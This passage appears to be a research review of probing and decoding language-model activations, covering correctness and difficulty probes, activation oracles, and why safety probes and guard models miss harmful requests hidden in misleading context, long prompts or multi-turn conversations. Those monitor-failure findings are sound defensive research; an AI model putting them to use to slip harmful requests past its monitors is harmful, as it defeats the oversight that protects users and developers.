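A classifier trained on trivia fails to predict success on GSM8K, where the problems take several steps. It was right 50% of the time, compared with 65% to 67% for one trained on GSM8K itself, so the activations do contain some information about success there. The direction that represents success on word problems must therefore be largely different from the one for facts. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, which is low for GSM8K and suggests that they had little room to write out their working. The result may not apply to models that write it out.

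Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think the direction also measures confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored low, even though the prompt pressed for an answer. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's scored highest. Fame would explain the second result just as well, because nearly any model can give Einstein's birth year.

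*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes one probe for the correct option and another for the option the model will pick. The probe for the model's pick was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the correct option was less accurate, but it beat the model's own answers on every benchmark. Some of that advantage may come from the probe's training on correct answers to similar questions, rather than from information in the model that its answers didn't reflect.

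### Hard for anyone, or hard for this model?

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) formalizes the content problem by writing a probe's prediction as φ(s_Q, s_M). Here s_Q is information about the question that different models can share, such as its subject and format, and s_M is information about the model itself.

Human difficulty ratings offer one way to study the difference, because they don't depend on any language model. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.88 for competition maths and 0.81 for competitive programming. The best correlation was only 0.58 for GSM8K, where the difficulty ratings were based on how well other language models did. Most of the best probes used middle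 layers and the final prompt token, although for maths the best position was sometimes as far as 16 tokens from the end.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.58 is hard to interpret because both the problems and the ratings differ. School word problems vary less in difficulty than competition problems, and that alone could lower the correlation. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed this confound by predicting both human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same competition problems. Their baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI that can reason at three levels of effort.

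| Rank correlation | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success, activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The activations still predict human difficulty better than they predict the model's own success, partly because the success labels are noisy. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five replies per problem, and at high effort all five were probably correct for many problems, so those problems can't be ranked against each other.

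However, the two probes don't measure the same thing. At every level of effort, the probe trained on GPT-OSS's success predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did, so it can't be measuring only what is hard for people. It could still be measuring what is hard for language models in general, rather than for GPT-OSS in particular.

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, along the direction for human difficulty, and steering towards "easy" improved its accuracy. But in their example, the model without steering repeats one word until it runs out of space, so steering may have helped mainly by preventing broken output. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model's approach to a problem depends on an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

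### Questions on which two models differ

The two-model test suggested for preference needs cases where the models differ, and these are easy to find for correctness. If Gemma gets a question right and Llama gets it wrong, a probe that measures only general difficulty can't predict which of them will succeed.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

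1. Record whether each model answers each question correctly.
2. Train a probe to predict one model's success from its own activations at the last token of the question.
3. Train another probe to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations.
4. Compare the two probes only on test questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

They trained both probes on all the training questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, the label would have been the exact opposite of the other model's success, so that model's probe could have scored well by predicting its own model's success and reversing the prediction.

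On the full test sets, a model's own activations were almost no better than other models' activations for predicting its success. Gemma's did slightly better on factual questions, but they were also usually the best for predicting the other models' success, so they may just represent questions well. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, which lets one model's activations predict another's success.

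The result is different on the disagreements. The table shows, at the best layer, the AUROC of the probe on a model's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's activations. The other models here include the larger Qwen 3 32B.

| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | +0.056 | +0.065 | +0.033 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | +0.081 | +0.030 | +0.039 |
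| HotpotQA (facts) | +0.035 | +0.042 | +0.031 |
| MATH | +0.005 | −0.007 | +0.011 |
| GSM1K (school word problems) | −0.145 | −0.090 | −0.096 |

All nine differences for factual questions favoured the model's own activations, and eight were statistically significant. The advantage was close to zero in early layers, became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, and grew with depth. This pattern would make sense if the advantage came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact, which depends on what the model has memorised. For maths there was no consistent advantage at any depth. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a maths problem determines how hard it is, so any model's activations can reveal its difficulty.

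The factual advantage is small in absolute terms too. Ashuach and colleagues report how much of the distance to a perfect score each advantage covers, from which the scores can be calculated. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an advantage of 0.081 covers 15.5% of the distance, so the other model's probe scored about 0.48 and Gemma's own about 0.56. Across the nine factual comparisons, the models' own probes scored between 0.53 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.50. A correctness probe's accuracy on ordinary questions must therefore come mostly from information that other models share.

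The test may also exaggerate the advantage. Llama's activations probably contain some information about whether Llama will succeed, and on these questions Gemma always fails when Llama succeeds. A probe on Llama's activations that picked up this information would do worse than guessing, which would make Gemma's probe look better. Some of the other models' probes scored slightly below 0.50, which fits this explanation. But it can't explain the whole result, because the models' own probes scored above 0.50.

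The same restriction could make the test work for preference. Researchers would train the probes on all tasks and then score them only on pairs of tasks where the two models choose differently.

Whether a probe for general difficulty is enough depends on the use. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) describes a linear probe on selected neurons that estimates whether a problem is hard before the model samples several answers. General difficulty may be enough for that. Choosing which of several models should answer requires a prediction for each one. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and sent every problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of their strongest model at about 70% lower cost. The models differed greatly in strength and price, so the savings don't require much information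 about each model's particular weaknesses.

### What the model computes before it writes its reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A probe at the end of the prompt can read the answer if the model already has it. Otherwise, the model has to find the answer while writing, and the probe can at best predict how that work will go.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, studied this with short chains of equations such as "A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=?". After three solved examples, the model writes out the steps and gives the value of A. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable at every token and layer, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The result is a map that shows where each value first becomes readable. For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest accuracies in each part were as follows:

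| Variable | Operations needed | Before the written steps | During them |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 49.0% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The model computes C as soon as it has read the equation for C, but it doesn't reliably combine C with the other numbers until it writes the steps down. Kudo and colleagues found much the same pattern in models from the Yi, Llama and Mistral families. Qwen also computed values the question didn't require. When the prompt included an irrelevant equation, the value of that equation's variable was readable with 99.1% accuracy before the written steps.

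A linear probe could add two digits itself if the vector only stored the two digits, so high accuracy for C might not mean that the model had done the sum. The problems mix addition and subtraction, which makes this much harder for the probe because the effect of the second digit depends on the operator.

Patching gives stronger evidence. Kudo and colleagues used problems like "A=1+B, B=2+4; A=?". They took vectors from a run in which B was 2+3 and inserted them from layer 12 upwards, at the last digit of B's equation and the token after it. The final answer changed to match the inserted value in all 2,000 cases. Inserting vectors at the last three tokens of the prompt, where B was hard to read, never changed the answer. But the first intervention also had no effect when the researchers made the model keep the original written steps. So the value computed in advance influences the answer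 through the written steps, and the model follows those steps when the two conflict.

The models solve these tiny problems almost every time, writing only a few short equations. GPT-OSS writes much longer reasoning, and predictions made at the prompt get worse as its reasoning effort increases. On three sets of maths problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether the most common of five answers would be correct.

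| Effort | Problems solved | Linear probe, AUROC | Small neural network, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The neural network's recovery at high effort suggests that some of the information remains in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the finding wasn't consistent: when the researchers predicted the success rate on competition problems, the neural network's correlation dropped to 0.11 at high effort, below the linear probe's 0.40.

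Kudo and colleagues' maps suggest another reason for the decline. If the model hasn't carried out the steps that decide the outcome, its activations at the prompt can't fully reflect whether those steps will succeed. More reasoning also gives the model more chances to find and correct a mistake. A problem's difficulty for humans doesn't depend on the model's later steps, which fits the steady correlation of 0.83 to 0.84 at all three levels of effort.

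GPT-OSS also wrote longer reasoning for problems that people find hard, including many that it could solve reliably. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that reasoning length follows human difficulty more than the model's own risk of failure. But in their data, longer reasoning was also associated with lower success, so a probe that predicts long reasoning may still give some warning of failure. A fair test of this would compare problems that people find equally hard.

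## Reading activations out in words

Predicting a reply's correctness, length and chosen option requires a separate probe and set of labels for each. A more flexible approach is to feed the activations into a second language model, called a decoder, and ask it questions in ordinary English. A researcher could ask whether the original model assesses a request as dangerous, and then ask what makes it dangerous. However, the decoder may infer the prompt's content from the activations and answer from that, without reading any assessment by the original model.

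### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a copy of the model, with no further training, as the decoder. Suppose the model has read "the World Cup winner Italy". The researcher records the vector at the last token, gives the copy the prompt "The official currency of" followed by a placeholder, and replaces the placeholder's vector with the recorded one. If the copy continues with "is the euro", the vector contained enough information to identify Italy.

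The method is unreliable because the copy was never trained to process a middle-layer vector where it normally gets a word. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried a version of it on scientific documents with a small Qwen model. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A different prompt recovered some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs still got stuck repeating text.

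### Training a decoder on questions and answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained the decoder for this job. They started from a copy of the target model, the one whose activations they wanted to read, and built each training example as follows:

1. Write an instruction that gives the target model a distinctive goal or persona, such as "Imagine you are a pirate", and add an ordinary question, such as "What color is the sky?"
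2. Run the target model and record its vectors at layer 15.
3. Have another language model write a question and answer about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".
4. Insert the recorded vectors at the decoder's input layer, follow them with the question, and adjust the decoder's weights to make the answer more probable.

The full set has 16,732 examples. In some of them, the decoder gets only the vectors from "What color is the sky?" and not those from the instruction. Otherwise it could learn to read the word "pirate" from that word's own vector.

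Pan and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to pretend to be a famous person and gave the decoder only the vectors from the user's message. When all 25 candidates were scientists, the decoder identified the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which saw the user's message and the reply. The decoder only had to recover a name from the hidden instruction, though, whereas GPT-4 had to infer the persona from the reply. The test shows that information about the instruction reaches the user's tokens, but not that the decoder can read a model's assessment of a task.

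Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the approach to about a million training examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the decoder predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. They call the resulting decoders activation oracles. The researchers add each recorded vector *v* to a placeholder's vector *h* after the oracle's second layer:

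h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as *h*, so the oracle can take vectors from different layers without separate adjustments.

| Method | Tokens it reads | Layers it reads | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | usually one | usually one | one number or label |
| Patchscopes | the last token of a phrase | layers 1 to 15 in the main tests | continuation of a prompt |
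| LatentQA | all tokens of a chosen passage | layer 15 of 32 | answer to any question |
| Activation oracle | one or many | 25%, 50% and 75% depth in training, 50% in tests | answer to any question |

The researcher can ask a decoder a new question without rerunning the target model. Unlike an unfinished sentence added to the prompt, the question can't change what the target model computes, because the activations already exist. But a decoder is more powerful than a linear probe, so its correct answers are weaker evidence about what the target model represents. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles often guessed wrong and gave an answer even when they had little information.

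### Answering from a reconstructed prompt

Pan and colleagues also tested their decoder on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. It averaged 70% over six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for Patchscopes. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a decoder needs the activations to pass such tests. They trained their own LatentQA decoders and compared them with an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text and the question.

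| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder, from activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model, from the text | 64% | 68% |

The model given only the text did at least as well as either decoder, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a decoder extracted information from the activations that wasn't already in the prompt.

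Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough information to rebuild the prompt. They trained a Llama model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 vectors, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama with no access to the activations. The second Llama averaged 64% on the same six kinds of fact, compared with 61% for the LatentQA decoder when it also used only layer 15. Reconstructions from a single token's vector were much less accurate, and the best version averaged 31%. The LatentQA decoder could therefore reach its 61% by reconstructing the prompt internally, though the experiment doesn't prove that it does.

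To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of people who don't exist. The decoders never saw these biographies. In one version, the details fit the person's name (someone with an Italian name might come from Italy). In a second, they shuffled the details, and in a third, they made up both the names and the details. The table shows Llama's average accuracy on six details, such as favourite food and country of origin.

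| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Details shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Names and details made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The decoders did well only when they could guess the details from the name. Even when the activations came from a model trained on the shuffled details, the LatentQA and Patchscopes answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes' 12% is probably luck, because it is scored as correct if any of its outputs contains the right answer, and there are few sports or board games to guess from.

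The researchers also tried the reverse, with a decoder that had been trained on the made-up biographies and a target model that hadn't. The LatentQA decoder still got 12% to 45% of the details right, although none of them could have come from the target model. Each detail had at most ten possible values, so the lowest scores could come from guessing, but even then the decoder would be choosing among values it had learnt in its own training.

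### What the activation oracles add

Karvonen and colleagues answered this criticism with their own version of the shuffled biographies. The prompt contained only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had never seen the biographies. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to 14% with a full oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, although additional kinds of training data made no clear difference there.

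These scores are low, but the activations may not contain much more information. The fine-tuned models got over 80% of open questions about the biographies right, yet did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. A model given only a name is also unlikely to retrieve that person's favourite food, so a decoder's failure doesn't always mean it reads activations badly.

A game of Taboo gives stronger evidence. Each target model had learnt to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have found it by reconstructing the text.

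Oracles are less convincing in ordinary use. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and produced confident fabrications when asked for details. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post on the same work, gives an example in which the target model was counting circular arrangements of plates, but the oracle's answer mentioned the letters in BANANA.

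The post also explains why a correct answer can be misleading. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered the topic from nearby words and guessed the uncertainty. Oracles are good at recovering nearby text because around 600,000 of their training examples teach them to predict it. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on the target model's own replies and supplied activations from more layers, but they describe the gain in capability as marginal.

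*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead makes the reconstruction explicit. One model turns the final token's vector into text without seeing any question, and another answers the question from that text alone. A researcher can then check whether the text contains anything that wasn't in the prompt.

### Where a model's activations hold reportable content

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses no decoder. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer *l*, the researchers compute a matrix

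J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

over 1,000 prompts, all tokens *t*, and all tokens *t′* from *t* onwards. Each entry shows how much a small change to one number in the vector at layer *l* changes one number at the final layer. Multiplying a new vector by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

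The lens applies the same matrix to every prompt, so it can't reason about the text as a decoder can. But its readout may still repeat words from the prompt, and the standard version misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly meaningless. From about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, they often named abstract concepts that were neither in the text nor about to appear in the reply. Beyond 92%, they mostly predicted the next token. The 38% to 92% range includes the layers that LatentQA and the activation oracles read in their tests.

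The early layers might contain content that the lens can't detect. To check, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names and tracked the activations through the model without the lens. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38% depth, they switched sharply from one country to the other, so the model's processing does seem to change there.

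The lens also showed reportable content well before the end of the prompt. In the message about taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the readout at "is" in "my pain is gone" included "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the dose was 1,000 milligrams, it included "safe". The pre-trained model's readout at that word was about pain in both cases. Chat training therefore seems to make a judgement of the dose available while the model is still reading the user's message. However, that judgement could be part of how the model represents the message's content rather than an assessment of the task.

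Changing what the lens reads often changes the model's answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", and exchanging the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar exchanges worked on 70% of 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5. Another prompt described a series of choices ending in A and gave the model a reason either to repeat A or to switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words for the appropriate strategy, and exchanging the two strategies flipped the choice either way.

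The model can readily report only a small part of what its activations hold. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A linear probe can read either part, so it may detect information that the model can't readily report.

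The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, although no line length appeared in the readout. Line lengths appeared only when the prompt asked for them. Conversely, "Spanish" appeared in the readout while the model continued a Spanish passage, but replacing it with "French" didn't change the continuation.

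### When a verbal readout counts as evidence

A decoder might read the activations at the end-of-turn token and output that the model would rather not do the task. That answer is hard to test, so it's better to ask the decoder which of two tasks the model would choose and compare its answers with the model's actual choices. The researcher should fix the question and the scoring before seeing any answers.

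The decoder then has to outperform a language model that gets the same question, the same number of attempts, and the whole prompt as text, including any hidden instructions. A copy of the decoder that receives text instead of activations would be a good comparison, as would a model that answers from a reconstruction of the prompt.

The decoder's answers should also match the target model when the two models would respond differently. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs where this happens. To test preferences, a researcher could fine-tune the target model to prefer tasks it used to avoid and leave the decoder unchanged. If the decoder reports the new preference when the prompt is the same as before, it can't have got it from the text or from its own preferences. The fine-tuning data should include plenty of ordinary conversations, as Karvonen and colleagues' did for Taboo, because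 narrow training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

Even then, the decoder's description may be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a related method, in which one model describes an activation in English and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The description might be "the model believes it is being tested" when the activation only reflects that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Changing the activation wouldn't show which description is right, because the effect on behaviour would be the same under either. To tell them apart, the researcher needs prompts in which these features vary separately, such as an artificial-looking prompt that the model doesn't treat as a test.

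A decoder's failure to report reluctance is informative only if the same decoder has detected reluctance in that model before. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. In its Taboo experiments, oracles built from a model that kept a secret word rarely recovered that word.

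## When a reading at the last token fails

A low probe score is as ambiguous as a decoder's failure to report something. If a probe at the final prompt token misses a dangerous request, the information may never have reached that token, in which case no probe there could have found it. Or the information may be present in a direction that the probe doesn't measure.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by training a second probe at the same token, with examples of the failure added to the training data. If the new probe correctly classifies further examples, the information was present at that token and the original probe failed to detect it. If the new probe fails but a probe at an earlier token succeeds, the summary at the end of the prompt probably lacks the information, at least in a linear form.

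### Harmful requests in misleading context

The workshop paper *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes at the final prompt token of three chat models. The probes follow the design of a monitoring system called SafeSwitch. Each compresses the activation vector to 64 numbers and uses them to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful requests and benign prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, first alone and then embedded in misleading context. The benign test prompts came from XSTest, and many of them contain alarming words.

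| Final-token probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests detected | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests detected in misleading context | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| False alarms on benign prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The requests are the same in both conditions, so the drop must come from the context. The probes also detected at least 96% of the plain requests in two other collections, so unfamiliar requests don't explain it. A lower threshold would catch more of the embedded requests, but it would also raise false-alarm rates that are already high. In SafeSwitch, the probe decides whether a second component, which handles refusals, runs, so that component doesn't run when the probe misses a request.

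Wider probes didn't reliably help. When Doda increased the width from 64 to 1,024, detection of the embedded requests rose to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral (87.6%) and fell to 55.7% in OLMo.

A test for this failure needs both harmful and harmless requests in the same misleading contexts. Plain requests can't reveal the failure, and without harmless requests in those contexts, a probe that reacted only to the context would seem to work perfectly.

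It is less clear whether the information reached the final token. Doda computed the direction from the average benign training prompt to the average missed prompt, and measured the share of its squared length that lies in the 64 dimensions the probe can read. This was 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for the direction that separates plain harmful requests from benign prompts. In Llama, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a random direction would have a share of about 1.6% (64/4,096). The probe can read very little of the average difference between the missed prompts and benign ones. But part of that difference comes from the misleading context itself, so the direction may have little to do with harm.

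Doda also applied the same probes to earlier tokens. He found the original request word for word in 87 of Llama's 250 missed prompts, 65 of Mistral's 118 and 127 of OLMo's 328. In all of these, the probe flagged the request at its own tokens. The highest score within the request averaged 0.998 in Llama, compared with 0.174 at the final token. Doda concludes that the probe can detect the evidence of harm earlier in the prompt but no longer at the end.

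This evidence is weaker than it seems, because taking the maximum score over all tokens flagged every benign XSTest prompt as well as every embedded harmful request. In Llama, the highest scores in the benign prompts averaged 0.998 too. A high score at one token is therefore almost no evidence that a request is harmful. One likely reason is that Doda trained the probes only on vectors from the final token, so their scores at other tokens have no clear meaning. The recoverable cases also make up only 35% to 55% of the misses.

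A better test would train a probe at the end of the embedded request and compare harmful with harmless requests there. Moving the probe to the last instruction token wouldn't be enough, because in these prompts that token may belong to the surrounding text. The probe missed these requests, but we don't yet know whether another probe at the final token could have caught them.

### Scoring the whole sequence

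Doda then built a trajectory model, which scores the sequence of vectors across the user's text:

1. Reduce each token's vector to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training vectors vary most.
2. Fit one hidden Markov model to the sequences from harmful training prompts and another to those from benign ones. Each model assumes that every token is in one of two hidden states, that each state produces vectors with its own typical values and spread, and that the next state depends only on the current one.
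3. For a new prompt, compute how probable its sequence *z* is under each model, and compare the two:

s = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z) − log p_benign(z)]

*T* is the number of tokens. If a 50-token prompt has a score of 0.2, its sequence is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable under the harmful model as under the benign one. Dividing by *T* keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda chose the threshold using only the plain training prompts.

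| Trajectory model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests detected in misleading context | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Final-token misses recovered | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| False alarms on benign prompts | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model catches more harmful requests than the final-token probe and raises fewer false alarms. But only the harmful test requests came with misleading context. Neither hidden Markov model was trained on such context, and the one for harmful requests may fit unfamiliar text slightly better for reasons unrelated to harm. Harmless requests in the same contexts would test this.

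The results also don't show that the order of the tokens matters. Doda compared the trajectory model with the maximum over tokens, which is especially prone to false alarms. A probe trained on the average of the same vectors, or a trajectory model fitted to shuffled tokens, would be a fairer comparison. Doda presents the trajectory model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and leaves its robustness to adaptive attackers for future work.

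### Long prompts

In a long prompt, a dangerous request may be a tiny part of the text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested whether 15 guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, could detect them. On average, the models detected 76.0% of the passages in texts of about 250 words, but only 25.1% in texts of about 32,000 words. Their average accuracy on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points.

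To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers also filled long texts with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so dilution seems to cause most of the loss and length a smaller part.

Like last-token probes, the six guard models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail decide from the last token of the input. The share of that token's attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest texts to the longest. Multiplying attention to the passage by eight in selected heads raised detection by 6.4 points, but doing so in random heads didn't help. Leaving only the unsafe passage visible raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, while leaving only an equal amount of random filler visible lowered it to 24.0%.

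These results suggest that less information about the unsafe passage reaches the last token. But the gain from stronger attention was small, and a new classifier trained at the same token might still recover some of what the guard models missed. Gemma 3 could have more trouble than these models because only ten of its 62 layers can attend directly to text more than 1,024 tokens back.

Kramár and colleagues' probes on Gemini read every token, so a poor summary at the last one can't explain why they missed attacks. In long prompts, their windowed readout caught nearly all the attacks that their mean readout missed, so the activations contained the information.

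Having a language model read the text doesn't always work either. When prompted to detect attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of those hidden in long prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%.

A developer can test for this kind of failure before deployment by placing the same request in harmless text of increasing length and plotting the detection rate. The request's position should also vary. Kramár and colleagues put attacks at the start of the prompt, at the end and just before the last block of code. The test also needs harmless prompts of the same length to measure false alarms.

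### Long conversations

Even a fairly short conversation can be hard to classify, because its harmful purpose may only emerge over several turns. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and become malicious. The windowed readout missed 26% of these attacks, compared with 8.6% of attacks in short prompts, even though its training data included similar conversations. Another readout missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% when given the text, so many of these attacks can be recognised from the text. The comparison doesn't show whether the activations lacked the information or the probes failed to extract it.

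The meaning of a probe's direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer already filled in, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then computed a margin over all the questions:

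margin = Σ (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe gives wrong answers higher factuality scores than correct ones overall.

At first, the researchers could reverse the margin by telling the model it was "opposite day" and showing it a few false answers. The probe might therefore have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. To prevent this, they added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labelling the correct answers as factual.

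They then replayed two scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic. By the researchers' labels, the accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. On general questions it was still 95% after both conversations.

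Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the activations follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted debate about consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect, even when they covered similar subjects. When the researchers added a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies about chakras, the margin moved part of the way back but stayed below zero. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. The researchers tested only a few conversations, so it's unclear how common such reversals are.

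These readings come from the answer, which comes after an ordinary prompt ends. In a separate steering experiment at the token just before the answer, the researchers found a direction that made the model more likely to say yes when there was no earlier conversation. After the conversation about chakras, the same direction made it more likely to say no. After the one about consciousness, the direction had roughly its usual effect.

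When the margin is negative, the probe ranks wrong answers above correct ones, so the activations still distinguish the two, but the probe's direction no longer corresponds to its label. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the probe is for. A fact probe's reading should stay the same whatever role the model plays, but a preference probe's reading should change if the new role has different preferences, as Gilg and colleagues' probe partly did with prompted personas.

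A researcher can check for such a reversal by asking questions with known answers at several points in a conversation, in a temporary branch that doesn't affect the rest. The questions have to be about the topic of the conversation, because general questions would have missed both reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found.

### Changed weights

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a probe can fail even on the prompts it was trained on. The clearest example is the sadistic version of Qwen-3.5-122B, which Gilg and colleagues trained on only 1,485 examples. The preference probe stopped working, but the model's scores on tests of general knowledge and maths stayed within about a point of the original's, so those tests would not have revealed the failure.

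| Probe trained on | Correlation with the default assistant's preferences | Correlation with the sadist's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuned sadist | 0.05 | 0.71 |

A new probe on the fine-tuned model reached 0.71, so the model's activations still contain information about preference that the old probe misses. The old probe may have kept predicting the default assistant's preferences, which would often be wrong because the fine-tuned model ranks harmful requests highest and maths lowest.

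Probes usually transfer much better between prompted personas, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7, but those results come from Gemma, so the difference could be due to the model. The sadist readings also used a persona prompt on top of the new weights, so that experiment changed both the prompt and the weights.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Gilg and colleagues also trained a preference probe on Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters. In every case, the probe predicted the new preferences better than the original model's preferences did. One misaligned version's preferences correlated at −0.14 with the original model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. The probe's results are slightly inflated because Gilg and colleagues picked the best of five layers for each character.

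Probes for harmfulness seem to survive retraining better. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four pre-trained models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by a stronger model. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

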